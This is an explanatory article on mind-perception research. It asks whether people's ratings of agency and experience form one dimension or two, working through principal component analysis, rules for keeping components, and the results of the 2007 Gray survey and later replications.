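# Is perceived mind a single dimension? The evidence from ratings of agency and experience

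## What it means for perceived mind to have one dimension

Mind perception is a branch of psychology that studies which mental capacities people attribute to other people, animals, objects, gods and machines. A mind attribution is a person's judgment that an entity has or lacks some capacity, such as feeling pain or remembering. For example, someone who rates a frog as able to feel fear has made a mind attribution. Researchers collect these judgments as ratings and look for patterns in them, leaving aside whether the entity really has the capacity.

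If perceived mind has a single dimension, each entity has a place on one scale from no mind to full mind, and that place determines how people rate it for planning, pain, hunger, memory and the rest. Knowing that people credit an entity with a good deal of planning would then be enough to place it roughly on the scale and so predict how much pain they credit it with. If perceived mind has two dimensions, an entity with the same planning rating might receive almost any rating for pain.

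Researchers mostly assumed a single scale until Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) argued in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* for two dimensions, which they called experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel and sense. It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself. It included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The survey wording was broad. "Pain" covered both physical and emotional pain, and "planning" meant making plans and working toward a goal.

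"Agency" and "experience" are names for groups of mental capacities found by statistical analysis, and some capacities fit their group's name loosely. The psychologist Bertram Malle observes that memory and emotion recognition are not obviously forms of agency, and that several capacities, including consciousness and personality, fall almost exactly between the two groups. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) proposes three to five dimensions instead. Other psychologists have since reported only one. Some of this disagreement is about how people see minds, but much of it comes from how the dimensions are calculated.

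### From correlations to components

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To compute it, an analyst standardizes the ratings of each capacity by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each capacity then has a variance of 1, and the correlation is the average product of the two standardized scores. An analyst can also use r to predict one rating from another. If an entity is one standard deviation above average on planning, the best straight-line prediction is that it is r standard deviations above average on pain. This prediction is good when r is 0.9, but when r is 0.2 it is hardly better than ignoring planning, because planning accounts for only r squared, or 4 percent, of the variance in pain.

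Eighteen capacities yield 153 correlations, which are too many to take in by eye, so principal component analysis is used to condense them. A principal component is a sum of the ratings, weighted to capture as much variance as possible. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method as a search for new variables that successively maximize variance while staying uncorrelated. The variance a component captures is its eigenvalue. Each standardized capacity has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of capacities, and a component with an eigenvalue of 3 captures as much variance as three capacities.

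The simplest example has two capacities, planning and pain, whose standardized ratings have a positive correlation r. The first component is their sum and the second is their difference, each divided by √2 so that the squared weights add up to 1. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2r, and dividing the sum by √2 halves its variance, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + r. The same steps for the difference give 1 − r. The two eigenvalues total 2, so the first-component share, the percentage of all variance that the largest component captures before rotation, is (1 + r)/2.

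| Correlation r | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 95% |

With only two capacities, such as planning and pain, the first dimension accounts for at least 50 percent of the variance even if the two are unrelated. A share of 60 percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2, so planning barely predicts pain. The minimum share falls as more capacities are added. When p capacities all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r, and dividing it by p gives the share. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a share of 75 percent for two capacities but only 53 percent for eighteen. By this standard, the 88 percent that Gray and colleagues reported for eighteen capacities is very high.

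When all the correlations are positive, all the weights in the first component have the same sign, so the component will always look like a general "amount of mind" scale. Because this resemblance follows from the positive correlations, only the component's size gives an analyst further information.

Analysts who keep two or more components usually rotate them, which means re-expressing them so that each lines up with a recognizable cluster of capacities. Rotation redistributes the captured variance among the components without changing the total. In the two-capacity case with r = 0.9, the unrotated components capture 95 and 5 percent of the variance. After a 45-degree rotation, they capture 50 percent each. Planning then has a loading (a correlation with the component) of 0.85 on one and 0.53 on the other, and pain has the reverse. An analyst could therefore report from the same ratings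 that "one component captures 95 percent of the variance" or that "two components matter equally," so a reader has to check whether a percentage was computed before or after rotation.

A reader can also estimate the correlation between two capacities from their loadings. In Gray and colleagues' published table, planning has a loading of 0.55 on experience and 0.82 on agency, while pain has 0.89 and 0.41. Multiplying the matching loadings and adding the products gives a correlation of about 0.83 between planning and pain. For their set of entities, ratings of planning therefore predict ratings of pain, accounting for roughly two thirds of the variance, even though the two capacities belong to different dimensions.

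### How many components to keep

The largest component is always there. The dispute is over the ones behind it, and analysts have several rules for deciding when to stop.

Under the eigenvalue-above-1 rule, or Kaiser criterion, the analyst keeps every component that captures more variance than a single capacity contributes. This makes sense for a whole population, where unrelated capacities would all have eigenvalues of exactly 1. In a sample, chance correlations lift about half of them above 1. The methodologists Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, simulated data with no structure whatever, and with eight or more variables the rule produced more than two factors every time. (A factor is a close cousin of a component, a presumed common source behind a group of correlated ratings. Analysts use the same rules for both.)

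To make a scree plot, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the bend where the steep drop becomes a gentle slope. The analyst keeps the components before the bend, but two people can see the bend in different places.

Parallel analysis replaces visual judgment with a simulation. A computer shuffles the ratings within each column hundreds of times, which destroys any real relation between the capacities, and records the eigenvalues that chance alone produces. The analyst keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding ones from the shuffled data. Other analysts keep adding components until together they explain a set percentage of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70 percent as a common, if subjective, choice. With only two capacities, one component reaches 70 percent when the correlation between them is 0.4.

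An invented example shows how different the results of these rules can be. Suppose nine agency capacities and nine experience capacities are rated, and any two correlate at 0.9 if they are from the same group and at 0.72 if they are from different groups. By construction, there are two strongly correlated dimensions. Braeken and van Assen's formula for correlated factors gives a first eigenvalue of 14.68, a second of 1.72, and sixteen more of 0.1. The first component therefore accounts for 82 percent of the variance.

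- With the 70 percent cut-off, the analyst keeps one component.
- With the eigenvalue-above-1 rule, the analyst keeps two.
- On a scree plot, the plunge from 14.68 to 1.72 suggests one, while a strict reading upward from the flat end keeps both.
- With parallel analysis, the answer depends on how many rows the data have. If the rows are 400 people, shuffled ratings give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.5, and the second component survives. If the rows are 20 entities, shuffled ratings can give a largest eigenvalue of about 3.8 and a second one still well above 1.72, so the second component vanishes into the noise.

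Nothing about how people see minds differs between the 400 rows and the 20.

Parallel analysis is known to perform poorly when dimensions are strongly related. The eigenvalues have a fixed total, so a very large first eigenvalue leaves little for the second. Yet the analyst compares that second eigenvalue with one from shuffled data, where no large first component has reduced the remainder. Braeken and van Assen illustrate this with a simulated sample of 200, built from four factors of five variables each, with correlations of 0.6 between the factors. Parallel analysis found only one factor, while their own rule, which lowers the threshold after each large component, found all four. If agency and experience are distinct but closely related, parallel analysis will tend to merge them, at least when the list of capacities is short.

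The rules for choosing the number of components also disagree on actual mind ratings. Malle asked people which capacities they would want a home robot or a military robot to have. The eigenvalue-above-1 rule gave eight components, the scree plot six and parallel analysis three. Malle could not interpret the three-component solution and chose five components, which separated cleanly. In another sample, with 60 capacities, the first two rules gave between 6 and 13 components, and parallel analysis gave three or four. The rules agreed more closely when people rated what various agents can do instead of what they would like a robot to do. The counts were then four and three, and the fourth component had an eigenvalue of only 1.04.

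Fixing the rule for keeping factors before looking at the results stops researchers from choosing the number of factors they like, though the rule may still be wrong. The Stanford psychologists Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) did this in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They kept a factor only if it had an eigenvalue above 1, accounted for more than 5 percent of the variance and was the strongest factor for at least one capacity.

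### Entities, capacities and raters

Mind ratings can vary by entity, by capacity and by the person rating. Component analysis needs a flat table of rows and columns, so a researcher has to reduce these three dimensions to two. The capacities are normally the columns. The rows can be entities, people or pairings of the two, and this choice determines whether a correlation between planning and pain is calculated across entities, people or pairings.

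If a researcher averages the ratings over participants, each row of the data is an entity, and only differences between entities remain. One dimension then means that the entities fall into nearly the same order whichever capacity participants rate. If the researcher instead takes a single entity, such as a robot, and makes each row a participant, only differences between participants remain. One dimension then means that participants differ mainly in how much mind they attribute to the robot overall, so those who rate it higher on planning also rate it higher on pain.

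The first of these can hold even when the second does not. The table below shows invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. Each cell gives the rating for planning, followed by the rating for pain.

| Entity | Rater A | Rater B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Dog | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Adult human | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5.5, 5.5 |

The entities' average ratings for planning and pain correlate at 0.91. But for every entity, the rater who rates it higher on planning rates it lower on pain. Averaging removes this disagreement, so it can't be recovered from the averages.

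Many studies mix the two kinds of variation. Weisman and colleagues had each person judge either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, then analyzed everyone together. The ratings therefore differed partly because beetles differ from robots and partly because people disagree about each. The researchers had originally planned to analyze the beetle and robot raters separately, but came to see that plan as fundamentally flawed because it could pick up only disagreement about one entity and would miss differences between the two. That objection is fair if the aim is to cover both kinds of variation, but a researcher who wants to know how individuals differ in their view of robots would need the separate analysis.

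Capacities seldom form the rows, but the choice of them matters just as much. Calling them one dimension implies that any capacity added to the list would fall on the same dimension as those already there. No finite list can settle this. Malle notes that the 2007 survey had no items on perception, such as seeing or hearing, and represented some categories with a single item. A capacity with no similar items in the survey has little chance of forming a component that any of the usual rules would keep, since it adds only one unit of variance. Near-duplicates create the opposite problem, which psychometricians call "bloated specifics," factors that arise only because several questions have similar wording. A survey that asked about hunger, thirst and appetite would risk finding one.

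### Correlated ratings, one component, one concept

The sentence "perceived mind has one dimension" can mean that the ratings correlate, that one component is enough to describe them, or that people hold one concept of mind. Writers on the subject easily shift from one meaning to another, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

The weakest and least contested claim is that ratings correlate. This is far from enough to show that one component suffices. The invented case of nine agency and nine experience capacities still had two dimensions, even though every correlation was at least 0.72.

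Whether one component is enough depends on what the description is for. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example using nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component, with 78.8 percent of the variance, amounts to overall size. The second, with 16.7 percent, reflects shape, or how long a tooth is for its height and width. Despite its smaller share, shape separates a compact cluster, which probably belongs to one species, from a looser group that seems to come from a related animal. A second component of perceived mind could be similarly small and still capture a distinction that someone needs. It might reflect which capacities people attribute to an entity, after allowing for how much mind they attribute to it overall.

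The claim about concepts is different because it is about how people think, not about patterns in a table of ratings. The fossil data are not evidence that paleontologists confuse length with width, and Weisman and colleagues make the corresponding point about minds. In each session of the 2007 survey, a participant compared many entities on one capacity, so the rankings for joy and pain came from separate surveys. They argue that the similarity between these rankings does not show that people consider joy and pain closely related. Participants may just believe that dogs have plenty of both and robots have little of either.

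The argument does not rule out the one-concept reading, in which people rank entities alike on joy and pain because they consult a single impression of how much mind each one has. Averaged ratings look the same whether or not people do this. Other evidence could distinguish the two possibilities, such as an experiment that changes what a person believes about one capacity and measures whether their rating of another changes. Suppose a rater learns that a robot plans much better than they had thought. If they judge both planning and pain from one impression of mind, they should now credit the robot with somewhat more pain as well. If they only know that good planners are usually animals, they have no such reason, because they already knew this planner was a machine.

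## The 2007 survey: two factors, one of them carrying 88% of the variance

Before 2007, psychologists had largely not tested the single-scale assumption. Gray and colleagues pointed to studies of whether chimpanzees, young children and people with autism perceive minds, in which researchers had used many different indicators without asking whether these formed one dimension or several.

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) used a single scale of mind to test whether things seem to have more mind when they move at human speed. In their first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock by marking a 115-millimeter line that ran from "does not appear to have a mind" to "definitely appears to have a mind." Humans averaged 108 millimeters, a Venus flytrap 32 and a rock 6. The line has one dimension by design, so a rater who thinks a flytrap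 acts but doesn't feel can't record that distinction.

In three further studies, the researchers asked four questions about each target and averaged the answers into one mind score. For films of robots and animated shapes, they asked about consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence. The answers were consistent enough to justify averaging, with a mean Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (alpha measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, and normally runs from 0 to 1). But the researchers had not asked about pain, hunger or fear, so this consistency is not evidence that perceived feeling correlates with perceived intelligence.

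Researchers continued to use single scales for perceived mind after the 2007 survey. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue for one dimension and cite nine studies that treat perceived mind as one-dimensional, all published in 2007 or later. Daniel Wegner, who co-wrote the 2007 survey, also co-wrote three of these studies.

### How the survey worked

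Gray and colleagues collected their data on a website called Mind Survey. Each visitor chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen of these dealt with one mental capacity each, and the other six asked for a personal judgment, such as which character the visitor liked more. The 13 characters were:

- seven living humans: a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old infant, a 5-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent
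- three animals: a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee
- a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot built to interact socially with people

Visitors compared the characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs. For each pair, they marked on a five-point scale which character was more capable of, for example, feeling pain. The scale ran from "Much more this one" under one picture, through "Both equally," to "Much more this one" under the other (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*). Each character had a photo and a short description. Visitors were asked to draw on their own beliefs when judging God and the dead woman.

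The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, about 100 for each of the 24 surveys. The respondents were 30 years old on average; 64 percent were female, 78 percent white and 70 percent Christian.

Within each survey, a character appeared in 12 comparisons. The researchers averaged the results over everyone who took that survey, which gave them a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. The numbers are relative. A visitor who thinks neither the robot nor the dead woman feels any pain would answer "both equally," and so would a visitor who thinks both feel a little. The table therefore shows how each character compares with the others on a capacity, but not how much of that capacity people think it has. This is enough for computing correlations, which don't depend on the average level of each capacity.

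To look for some of the differences between respondents that averaging hides, the researchers split the sample in nine ways, including by gender, age, religious belief and dog ownership, and compared the halves on both dimensions for every character. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 12. More religious respondents, for example, saw more agency in God and less in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. Because the researchers scored every group with weights taken from the whole sample, they could detect whether groups placed characters differently, but not whether one group's ratings had more dimensions than another's.

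### What the 88 percent measures

The correlations between the 18 capacities gave two components with eigenvalues above 1. The larger had an eigenvalue of 15.85 (88 percent of the variance) and the other 1.46 (8 percent). Gray and colleagues kept both and applied a varimax rotation, which keeps the components uncorrelated while making each capacity load mainly on one of them where possible. Their paper lists 15.85 as the eigenvalue of Experience and 1.46 as that of Agency, which would lead a reader to conclude that Experience explains about eleven times as much variance as Agency.

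The paper's other figures show that the reported eigenvalues must come from before the rotation, although the authors do not make the calculation. A capacity's communality is the share of its variance that the two factors explain together. When the factors are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of the capacity's two squared loadings. The lowest communality in the survey was 0.82. Seven capacities load mainly on Agency, so each has a squared Agency loading of at least half of 0.82, or 0.41. A factor's variance is the sum of its squared loadings over all the capacities, so the variance of the rotated Agency factor is at least 7 × 0.41 = 2.87, about twice the 1.46 reported for it.

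The loadings in the supplement confirm this. Their squares add up to 8.73 for Experience and 8.57 for Agency, so each rotated factor captures about 48 percent of the variance. Reversing the rotation gives eigenvalues of 15.83 and 1.46, which match the published ones apart from rounding. Because the rotation was almost exactly 45 degrees, a capacity's loading on the first unrotated component is close to the sum of its two published loadings divided by √2, and its loading on the second is close to their difference divided by √2.

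| Capacity | Experience (rotated) | Agency (rotated) | First component (unrotated) | Second component (unrotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | −0.56 |

All 18 capacities load at about 0.8 or higher on the first unrotated component. This component, which explains 88 percent of the variance, therefore reflects what all the capacities, including planning and self-control, have in common. The second component explains 8 percent and contrasts hunger, fear and pain with self-control, memory and morality.

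Consciousness and thought fall between the two groups of capacities (consciousness is one of Malle's examples). Both are poor markers of either rotated factor but almost perfect markers of the first unrotated component. Some capacities should show this pattern if the characters differ mainly in their overall amount of mind.

Gray and colleagues do not report the correlations between capacities, but the first eigenvalue, 15.85, limits how high their average can be. No weighted sum of the ratings, with squared weights adding up to 1, can have more variance than the first component. The sum that weights all 18 capacities equally has a variance of 1 plus 17 times the average correlation, so that average can be at most (15.85 − 1)/17, or about 0.87. The average is close to this limit when all the capacities load similarly on the first component, as they do here. The published loadings imply an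 average of 0.87.

Some pairs are much less closely related than this average suggests. The weakest is hunger and self-control, with an implied correlation of about 0.32, so ratings of hunger would account for only about 10 percent of the variance in self-control. This pair is the best starting point for an argument that one scale is not enough.

### The case for a second dimension

The Agency–Experience contrast has an eigenvalue of 1.46, which passes the eigenvalue-above-1 rule that Gray and colleagues used, but that rule is lenient with only 13 characters. Thirteen rows of data allow at most 12 components, and their eigenvalues must add up to 18, so they average 1.5, slightly above the contrast's eigenvalue. Parallel analysis would almost certainly discard the contrast, because the second-largest eigenvalue in shuffled ratings would normally be well above 1.5.

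That test takes no account of how little variance the first component leaves. The first component accounts for 15.85, leaving 2.15 for up to 11 others, or about 0.2 each. The contrast accounts for 1.46 of that remainder, or two thirds. Random variation would be unlikely to concentrate so much in a single component. The second dimension is therefore small but systematic, and Braeken and van Assen's rule would keep it.

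Gray and colleagues also argued for two dimensions from the characters' scores. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience, a combination that a single scale cannot represent. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a news article on the findings, describes the infant as high in experience and low in agency. Ordinary adults scored highest on both dimensions and the dead woman scored lowest. Gray and colleagues also argued that the two dimensions relate differently to moral judgments, since deserved punishment followed Agency more closely and reluctance to harm followed Experience more closely.

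God and the infant are good evidence that people can credit an entity with one kind of capacity and largely deny it the other. But we can't tell how often people do this from 13 characters chosen by researchers. The first component captured 88 percent of the variance, so most of the 13 could be placed fairly well on a single scale. On average, the fetus and the man in a vegetative state were rated as having little agency and a middling amount of experience. Harvard University took this as a sign that people disagree about whether these two can feel. That may be true, but the averages would look the same if everyone had agreed on a middling amount.

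The article also calls the two dimensions "independent," which is fair in the sense that an entity can have either without much of the other. But the survey does not support the stronger claim that ratings of agency can't be used to predict ratings of experience. The rotated factors are uncorrelated because varimax requires them to be. Based on the published loadings, a plain average of the 11 Experience capacities would correlate at about 0.89 with a plain average of the seven Agency capacities across the 13 characters.

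Psychologists commonly score agency and experience by averaging the answers to a few questions about each. These scores can be strongly correlated even if the factors they are named after are not.

Gray and colleagues offered an explanation for why mind had seemed one-dimensional. Four of the personal judgments correlated with both dimensions, at between 0.38 and 0.72: liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy and believing that it has a soul. On this account, people combine agency and experience when they decide how much to value a character, and the combination looks like a single scale of mind. The eigenvalues suggest a simpler explanation, that ratings of the capacities already rise and fall together before anyone considers what a character is worth. A researcher who picked a handful of capacities and a mixture of people, animals and objects would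 usually have found something close to one scale.

### Replications in the United States and Japan

Weisman and colleagues repeated the survey with the same 13 characters and 18 capacities, but shortened the character descriptions to labels. They recruited 248 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They again found two dimensions resembling agency and experience. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from the experience side to the agency side, but none of the four had clearly belonged to either side in 2007.

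The researchers noted that their dimensions accounted for 42 and 39 percent of the variance, compared with 88 and 8 percent in the original survey. But they calculated their percentages after rotation, whereas the original survey's percentages are from before rotation. Rotating their published loadings back gives shares of about 75 and 7 percent, with a second eigenvalue of about 1.2, only just above the usual threshold.

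They then ran the survey with 40 capacities and 549 new participants to test whether the longer list explained why their own studies, where each person rated many capacities of one or two entities, had found three factors. Paired comparisons of the 13 characters again produced two dimensions, so the longer list was not responsible for the three factors, and the second dimension is not peculiar to the original list.

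The grouping of capacities under the two dimensions was less stable. Thought, an agency capacity in 2007, now loaded slightly more on experience, while consciousness moved to agency, along with seeing and feeling disrespected. When a capacity's two loadings are almost equal, small changes in the data can move it from one dimension to the other. Malle likewise notes that the replications recovered the main markers of experience but left several capacities between the two dimensions and a mixed collection under agency.

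In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) tested 500 Japanese participants aged 17 to 75. They dropped the 2007 survey's paired comparisons and had each participant rate seven entities (an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god) on all 18 capacities. They presented the entities in words, without pictures. Two components had eigenvalues above 1 (11.4 and 2.2).

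The table gives the shares before rotation for all four sets of ratings. Those for Weisman and colleagues are calculated from their loadings.

| Survey | Entities | Capacities | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 | 18 | 88% | 8% |
| Weisman and colleagues, original list | 13 | 18 | 75% | 7% |
| Weisman and colleagues, longer list | 13 | 40 | 62% | 7% |
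| Takahashi and colleagues | 7 | 18 | 63% | 12% |

The drop from 88 to 75 percent may be largely due to sample size. Gray and colleagues had about 100 people rate each capacity, while Weisman and colleagues had about 14. Averages over 14 people contain more chance error, which weakens correlations. The further drop to 62 percent needs another explanation, because the number of raters per capacity hardly changed. The longer list included capacities that fit the general pattern less well. Doing computations loaded at 0.77 on agency but only 0.16 on experience, and feeling calm had low loadings on both. So the 88 percent depends partly on which 18 capacities the original researchers chose.

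The component names in the Japanese data also need careful interpretation. Takahashi and colleagues called the larger component "experience," but all 18 capacities load on it at 0.62 or higher, including planning at 0.65. Planning loads on their "agency" component at 0.59, while pain and hunger load at −0.52 and −0.57. The squared loadings add up to the reported eigenvalues, so the components are unrotated. They are much like those obtained by reversing the 2007 rotation, with the first representing the overall amount of perceived mind and the second contrasting thinking and planning with bodily feeling.

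The robot and the supercomputer scored higher on "agency" than the adult human did, and the researchers suggested that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. But higher ratings for hunger, fear and pain lower an entity's score on this component. The machines could therefore outscore the adult human because they seem unable to feel these things, even if participants thought the human was the better planner. Comparing the ratings for planning and memory would be a better test of the cultural explanation.

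The researchers also worried that asking whether a robot can feel hunger tests what people know about robots more than how a robot strikes them. So they had the same participants rate the entities on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm or irrational and rational. The two largest components, which they called emotion and intelligence, accounted for 55 and 14 percent of the variance. Emotion correlated with their experience component at 0.80, and intelligence with their agency component at 0.75. The pattern of one large component and a smaller one therefore does not depend on asking about mental capacities by name. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception (2023)*, a survey of 181 people, also found two dimensions, using a related form of factor analysis and several rules for choosing the number of factors.

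The Japanese ratings differ most from the American ones in how well one kind of capacity predicts the other. In the 2007 survey, the implied correlation between planning and pain was 0.83. The Japanese loadings imply a correlation of only about 0.2, although this estimate is rougher because the two components leave more variance unexplained. Part of the gap may come from the method. Takahashi and colleagues appear to have analyzed individual ratings and averaged each entity's scores only afterward, so disagreement between participants would have weakened the correlations.

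The choice of entities probably matters as well. People may credit three of the seven, the god, the robot and the supercomputer, with planning but not with pain, and they are likely to do the reverse for the baby and the frog. In the 2007 survey, only two of the 13 characters, God and Kismet, were obvious candidates for planning without pain, and several others, from the dead woman to the healthy adults, ranged from low to high on both capacities. A second dimension can explain more of the variance in ratings of a list weighted toward gods and machines than in ratings of one made up mostly of humans and animals.

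## Four studies that found a single dimension

If the choice of entities affects how many dimensions emerge, a longer and more varied list should give a fairer answer. Most earlier studies had used 13 entities or fewer. Tzelios and colleagues ran four studies at UNSW Sydney, an Australian university, with 40 entities divided about equally into three kinds:

- 14 humans: an adult, a teenager, a child, an infant, a 6-month-old fetus, a fertilized egg, an elderly person, a blind person, a murderer, a person with dementia, a person with a drug addiction, a braindead person, a dead person and "you"
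- 12 animals: a chimpanzee, gorilla, dolphin, whale, elephant, dog, cat, rabbit, mouse, sparrow, fish and cockroach
- 14 others: a chair, a rock, a tree, nature, a cyclone, bacteria, a virus, God or a higher power, a university, a court of law, the International Red Cross, the United Nations, Google and Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant

The last study added an immigrant, a robber and an identity thief, because people may deny full humanity to such groups. The list had no robot, and Siri was the only clear machine, since Google could mean the search engine or the company. The researchers collected their data before Weisman and colleagues published their 2017 paper, so the students rated Siri years before ChatGPT appeared.

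Every student rated every entity on every capacity, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very Much"). All four studies asked about memory, self-control, morality and hunger. Studies 1, 2a and 2b also asked about pain and desire, while Study 3 asked about fear and pleasure instead. Study 1 also asked about sensing the environment, perceiving one's surroundings and being aware of the passage of time.

| Study | Students | Entities | Capacities | Order of questions | First-component share |
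|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 40 | 9 | Entity by entity | 84.78% |
| 2a | 39 | 40 | 6 | Entity by entity | 83.29% |
| 2b | 38 | 40 | 6 | Capacity by capacity | 82.20% |
| 3 | 156 | 43 | 6 | Capacity by capacity | 79.69% |

Six capacities are few, but the ones chosen did not obviously favor a single dimension. The small second component found in 2007 contrasted hunger, fear and pain with self-control, memory and morality. Each six-capacity study included five of these, so most of its capacities came from the two ends of the contrast, where a second dimension should be easiest to see.

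### Does the order of questions matter?

The researchers randomly assigned 77 students to Study 2a or 2b. Students in Study 2a rated each entity on all six capacities before moving to the next. Students in Study 2b rated all 40 entities on one capacity before moving to the next capacity.

Rating entity by entity can cause a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something influences every judgment about it. A student who has just given a dolphin 6 for memory might give it 6 for pain to be consistent, or out of habit. If this produced the single dimension, the first component should have explained clearly less of the variance in Study 2b, where students rated up to 39 other entities between rating a dolphin on one capacity and on the next. It explained only about one percentage point less, a negligible difference with samples of this size.

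The order of questions therefore does not explain the large first component. The 2007 survey supports this, because its first component was even larger although most visitors answered about only one capacity.

Students may still rely on one general impression of an entity whenever they rate it, however far apart the questions are. The comparison also uses only averaged ratings. If the entity-by-entity order made individual students' answers more uniform but left each entity's averages unchanged, the two shares would be the same.

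### Nine tests, repeated 500 times

To decide how many components to keep, Tzelios and colleagues applied nine tests to resampled data, a procedure called bootstrapping. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw students at random from the study until the new sample is as large as the original. The same student can come up more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the ratings over the students in the new sample, which gives a table of entities by capacities.
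3. Run a principal component analysis on the table.
4. Apply the nine tests and record how many components each one keeps.

The researchers ran 500 rounds for each study. In Study 1, eight of the nine tests kept one component in every round. The ninth, Ttest, kept one component in a single round, two in 326 and three in 147. In Study 2a, the same eight tests again kept one component in every round, while Ttest kept two in 216 rounds and one in 191. In Studies 2b and 3, all nine tests kept one component in most rounds. The closest result was from the Spectral test, which kept two components in 158 rounds of Study 2b.

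Ttest's different result is weak evidence. The software for the nine tests comes from Wang, Kornblau and Coombes (2018). In *Decomposing the Apoptosis Pathway Into Biologically Interpretable Principal Components*, they tried the tests on simulated data and found that Ttest often gave a number of components far from the true one. They also wrote a more conservative version, Ttest2, which kept one component in every round of all four studies. Tzelios and colleagues started with 13 tests but left out the results of four that performed poorly in these simulations.

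The agreement among the other tests is also less impressive than it seems, because seven of the nine are variants of one method, devised by Auer and Gervini. The method starts by assuming that fewer components are more likely. As that assumption is gradually strengthened, the best-supported number of components falls in steps to zero. The analyst chooses the largest number that stays best over a long stretch of this process, and the seven variants differ only in the definition of "long". Two of them, Kmeans1 and Kmeans3, are the same test when there are fewer than 55 variables. The four studies used six or nine capacities, so these two tests gave identical counts in all of them.

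The other two tests don't depend on this method. The rnd-Lambda test compares the sizes of the components with those from shuffled ratings, much as parallel analysis does. The broken-stick test compares them with the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random.

The 500 rounds varied the students but not the entities or the capacities. If individual ratings typically differ from an entity's average by about 1.5 points, an average over 38 students has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the tables from different rounds would have been very similar. The rounds show that the result did not depend on which students took part, but not whether it would hold for a different list of entities or capacities.

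### Could the tests have found a second dimension?

The broken-stick test keeps a second component only if its share of the variance is at least as large as the average second-longest piece of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are components. That average is 24 percent of the stick for six pieces, or (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6)/6, and 20 percent for nine. In Study 2a, the first of six components accounted for 83 percent of the variance, leaving 17 percent for the other five combined. The remainder was also too small in the other three studies, so the test could not have kept a second component in any of the four, however the remaining variance was divided. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* (Cangelosi and Goriely, 2007) notes that the broken-stick test tends to underestimate the number of dimensions.

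The shuffling test had the same problem. In shuffled ratings of about 40 entities, the second-largest eigenvalue would normally be about 1.3 with six capacities and about 1.5 with nine. In the real ratings, all the eigenvalues after the first added up to only 1.00 in Study 2a, 1.07 in Study 2b, 1.22 in Study 3, and 1.37 in Study 1, which had nine capacities. A second component would therefore have failed the test even if it had captured all the variance left by the first.

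The Auer–Gervini tests can keep a second component in such data, but they may also miss a real one. In the invented case of two related dimensions, with correlations of 0.9 within each group of capacities and 0.72 between the groups, the eigenvalue-above-1 rule finds both dimensions when each group has nine capacities. With three in each, the first eigenvalue is 4.96 and the second is 0.64, so the rule finds only one. The first component then accounts for 82.7 percent of the variance, between the shares in Studies 2a and 2b.

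The eigenvalue-above-1 rule, the broken-stick test and the shuffling test would all keep one component here. The simplest Auer–Gervini test, TwiceMean, would too. It calls a stretch long if it is more than twice the average length. One component is the best answer over a stretch of 4.4 units, two components over 1.8 and none over 0.2. Twice the average is 4.3, so only the stretch for one component is long enough.

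Tzelios and colleagues could therefore have found the shares they reported, and had nearly all their tests agree, whether the ratings reflect two distinct but strongly correlated dimensions or a single dimension plus some random variation.

The simulations by Wang and colleagues don't show how well the tests separate such dimensions. When they simulated several groups of positively correlated variables, variables from different groups correlated at 0.3 at most, and they never used fewer than 24 variables. The tests also gave different results on real data, the levels of 33 proteins in 511 leukemia patients. The broken-stick test kept one component, TwiceMean kept six and the shuffling test kept eight.

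### Why the 2007 survey reached the opposite conclusion

The first component in the 2007 survey accounted for 88 percent of the variance, more than in any of the four later studies. By this measure, the 2007 data are the closest to one-dimensional, even though the survey was used to argue for two dimensions. Harvard University announced that the survey's findings "overturn the traditional notion that people see mind along a single continuum."

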